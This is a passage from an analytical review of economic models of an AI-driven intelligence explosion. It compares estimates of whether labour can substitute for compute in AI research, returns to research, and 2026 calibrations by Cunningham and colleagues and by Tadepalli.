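| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Strong complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute. If the relevant input is compute, they bought more of an input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. If the relevant input is experiments, they spent more on an input whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

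Both estimates are uncertain. The first falls to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, if compute prices are calculated differently. The larger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a news report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would change only the constant in the equation, but both estimates could be biased if the true ratio changed over the years.

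The assumption is especially damaging for the second version, as Whitfill and Wu partly acknowledge. That version's equation includes training compute as an explanatory variable, but the research compute it is meant to explain is assumed to be a third of training compute. Compute therefore cancels out, and the −0.10 estimate reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. This is weak evidence that researchers need large experiments.

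### Returns to research

Even if labour can replace compute, an explosion also requires ideas not to get harder to find too quickly. Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × Y^λ

where θ is a constant and Y is research output from the CES formula. λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and φ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. The return to research is then

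r = λ / (1 − φ)

which is how many times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If AI systems can do all the work of human researchers, better algorithms increase the supply of labour, because the same chips can run more copies. Whether progress then accelerates without limit depends on both σ and r.

| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
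| Substitutes (σ > 1) | r > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1, ρ = 0) | r > 1/(1 − α) |
| Complements (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion without AI researchers. The middle condition is also hard to meet, even though there is no ceiling in that case, because r has to exceed 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds. Tadepalli lists earlier central estimates of r, all below 3: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models. Davidson calls the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is 0, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

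### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's strongest argument against a hard ceiling is that he thinks doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs to research, labour and compute, then grow with algorithmic efficiency, A. Doubling both inputs of the CES formula doubles its output whatever the value of ρ, so there is no ceiling, and the condition for an explosion is r > 1 even if labour and compute are complements.

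The argument fails if experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs. When algorithms improve, the company can use the gain to train a more capable model, but its experiments then have to be close to that model's scale. It can run no more of these experiments than before, so computing power limits the search as much as it did. The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that are small compared with the largest runs.

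As evidence that algorithms can keep improving despite limited computing power, Davidson points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the scale of the largest models, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts against a strict bottleneck. However, the number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for part of the shortage. Experiments may also have declined less at the leading companies, where researchers test most ideas for the largest models, than they did worldwide.

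Small experiments may be enough to find a big improvement but not to choose between several good candidates. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM showed up in models with a few million parameters, so researchers could have discovered it with little computing power. But in Agrusa and colleagues' tests of 4-bit training, the weaker recipes often looked better in early results.

The retraining experiments suggest that the largest past gains depended on scale. If so, a company with fixed compute might find few more gains of that size. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more optimistic interpretation, that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs because they expected their compute to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for such algorithms and find them.

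Davidson's other arguments concern the estimates of ρ. The data behind these estimates typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. And the estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

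These are good reasons not to rely on a number from manufacturing, but they don't provide a better one. Davidson's own range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, rests largely on his judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed-up.

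He also argues that within this range, the value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the CES formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives three times as much output at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

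### Two calibrations from 2026

In autumn 2026, Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli each compared recent data with the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| How AI progress helps research | Through a single capability score | Through the share of tasks AI can do, and its output per unit of compute |
| Requirement | 15% more research productivity for each point of capability | Returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency |
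| Estimate | About 9% | 3.45 for capability, 1.07 for efficiency |
| Assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Assumed growth in research effort | 3 times a year | 2.4 times a year |

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of log efficiency

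They estimate the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is log 3/log 3 = 1. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index on its published scale, where multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points. The research gain per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

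Their estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, little more than half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

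Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also self-reported and comes from the documentation of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Even if staff productivity did rise fourfold, total research output would rise by less, because research also needs compute. If labour has a weight of one third and ρ is 0, output rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3% per point.

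The 9% figure may also be too low for the present, because it is an average over more than a year and the gain per point has probably been rising. If half of the fourfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, had come with the last four points, the recent rate would be 17%, above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The next table shows the same calculation for several published rates, again assuming that research effort triples every year.

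| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, 9% would be enough. The break-even point is about sevenfold a year. Faster growth in research effort would move the threshold in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak is therefore fairly fragile.

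The calibration also leaves out several factors the researchers discuss elsewhere in the paper. Revenue from better models can pay for more chips, which would strengthen the feedback. AI systems may get better at optimising algorithms without getting better at much else. And an acceleration may be temporary if AI speeds up only some parts of research.

### Why efficiency may be the tighter constraint

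Tadepalli objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. In this model, AI's capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

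An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do faster and faster, but the pace of research is limited by the people who do the rest. Improving only capability lets AI do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

The return on efficiency is the ratio of two growth rates, both in natural logarithms per year:

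r_E = growth in efficiency / growth in research staff = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the fall in inference prices after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among three estimates from training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition and 0.09 for improvements that don't depend on scale. The 0.86 comes from staff numbers at frontier companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Together, the two figures imply that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

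The return on capability is

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff)

The time horizon grows at a rate g_h of 1.93 a year, and algorithms rather than compute account for a share s of 0.46 of that growth. The parameter k describes how working time is spread over short and long tasks. At its estimated value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, here written σ, is 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation. These values give 3.45, far above the threshold.

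The value of k is the weakest input. It comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours in METR's test collection, and that collection doesn't represent the mix of work in an AI company. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the return to 1.37. If σ were also 0, so that no task could make up for another, the return would be 0.53. Capability is therefore probably sufficient, but not certainly.

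To account for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only capability's return did in 37%, and only efficiency's return did in 7%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely constraint. The 49% depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it isn't the probability of an explosion.

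The model's main limitation is that it covers only inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. It omits training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli states this limitation and calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model's results also depend heavily on the inputs chosen.

| Growth in efficiency | Growth in research effort | r_E |
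|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (pooled estimate) | 0.86 (staff) | 1.07 |
| 1.17 (inference prices only) | 0.86 (staff) | 1.36 |
| 0.09 (scale-independent improvements only) | 0.86 (staff) | 0.10 |
| 0.92 (pooled estimate) | 1.15 (staff and experimental compute) | 0.80 |

In the last row, experimental compute counts as part of the research effort that produced past improvements. This change alone lowers the return below 1, even without including the further slowdown that would follow if experimental compute stopped growing while AI labour increased.

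Other omissions have the opposite effect. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also represents an AI system with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient at that task.

Cunningham and colleagues' return to research, 1, is close to Tadepalli's return on efficiency, 1.07. Their conclusions differ mainly because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is already sustaining itself, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, after AI has taken over a growing share of the tasks. Feedback could therefore be too weak to sustain progress now but become strong enough later.

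### Measurements that could settle the question

Some direct evidence on whether more AI labour keeps producing better algorithms comes from METR, which let AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small GPT-2 model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than human programmers' progress did. This fits the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. But the agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and later models might get further.

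Tadepalli thinks the most valuable thing to measure is how fast frontier models are becoming more efficient, and how that rate responds to research effort. Knowing the rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

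Companies already have much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for. They could publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and a breakdown of their research spending by staff, experiments and inference. They could also measure efficiency gains at several scales, which would help show how much progress depends on larger training runs. A randomised trial could measure how much more research people get done with a more capable model.

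Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute to find out whether labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Such trials are expensive, so a company could vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

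The managers' answers could distinguish Whitfill and Wu's two results. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 47% if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is 0. But the answers couldn't settle the argument between Davidson and Epoch AI, because the predicted gains from doubling are too close, at 38% if ρ is −0.4 and 41% if ρ is 0. An experiment with a hundred times the labour could settle it, because output should rise to 3.9 times its original level if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times if ρ is 0. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but one might be able to run a hundred times as many AI agents.
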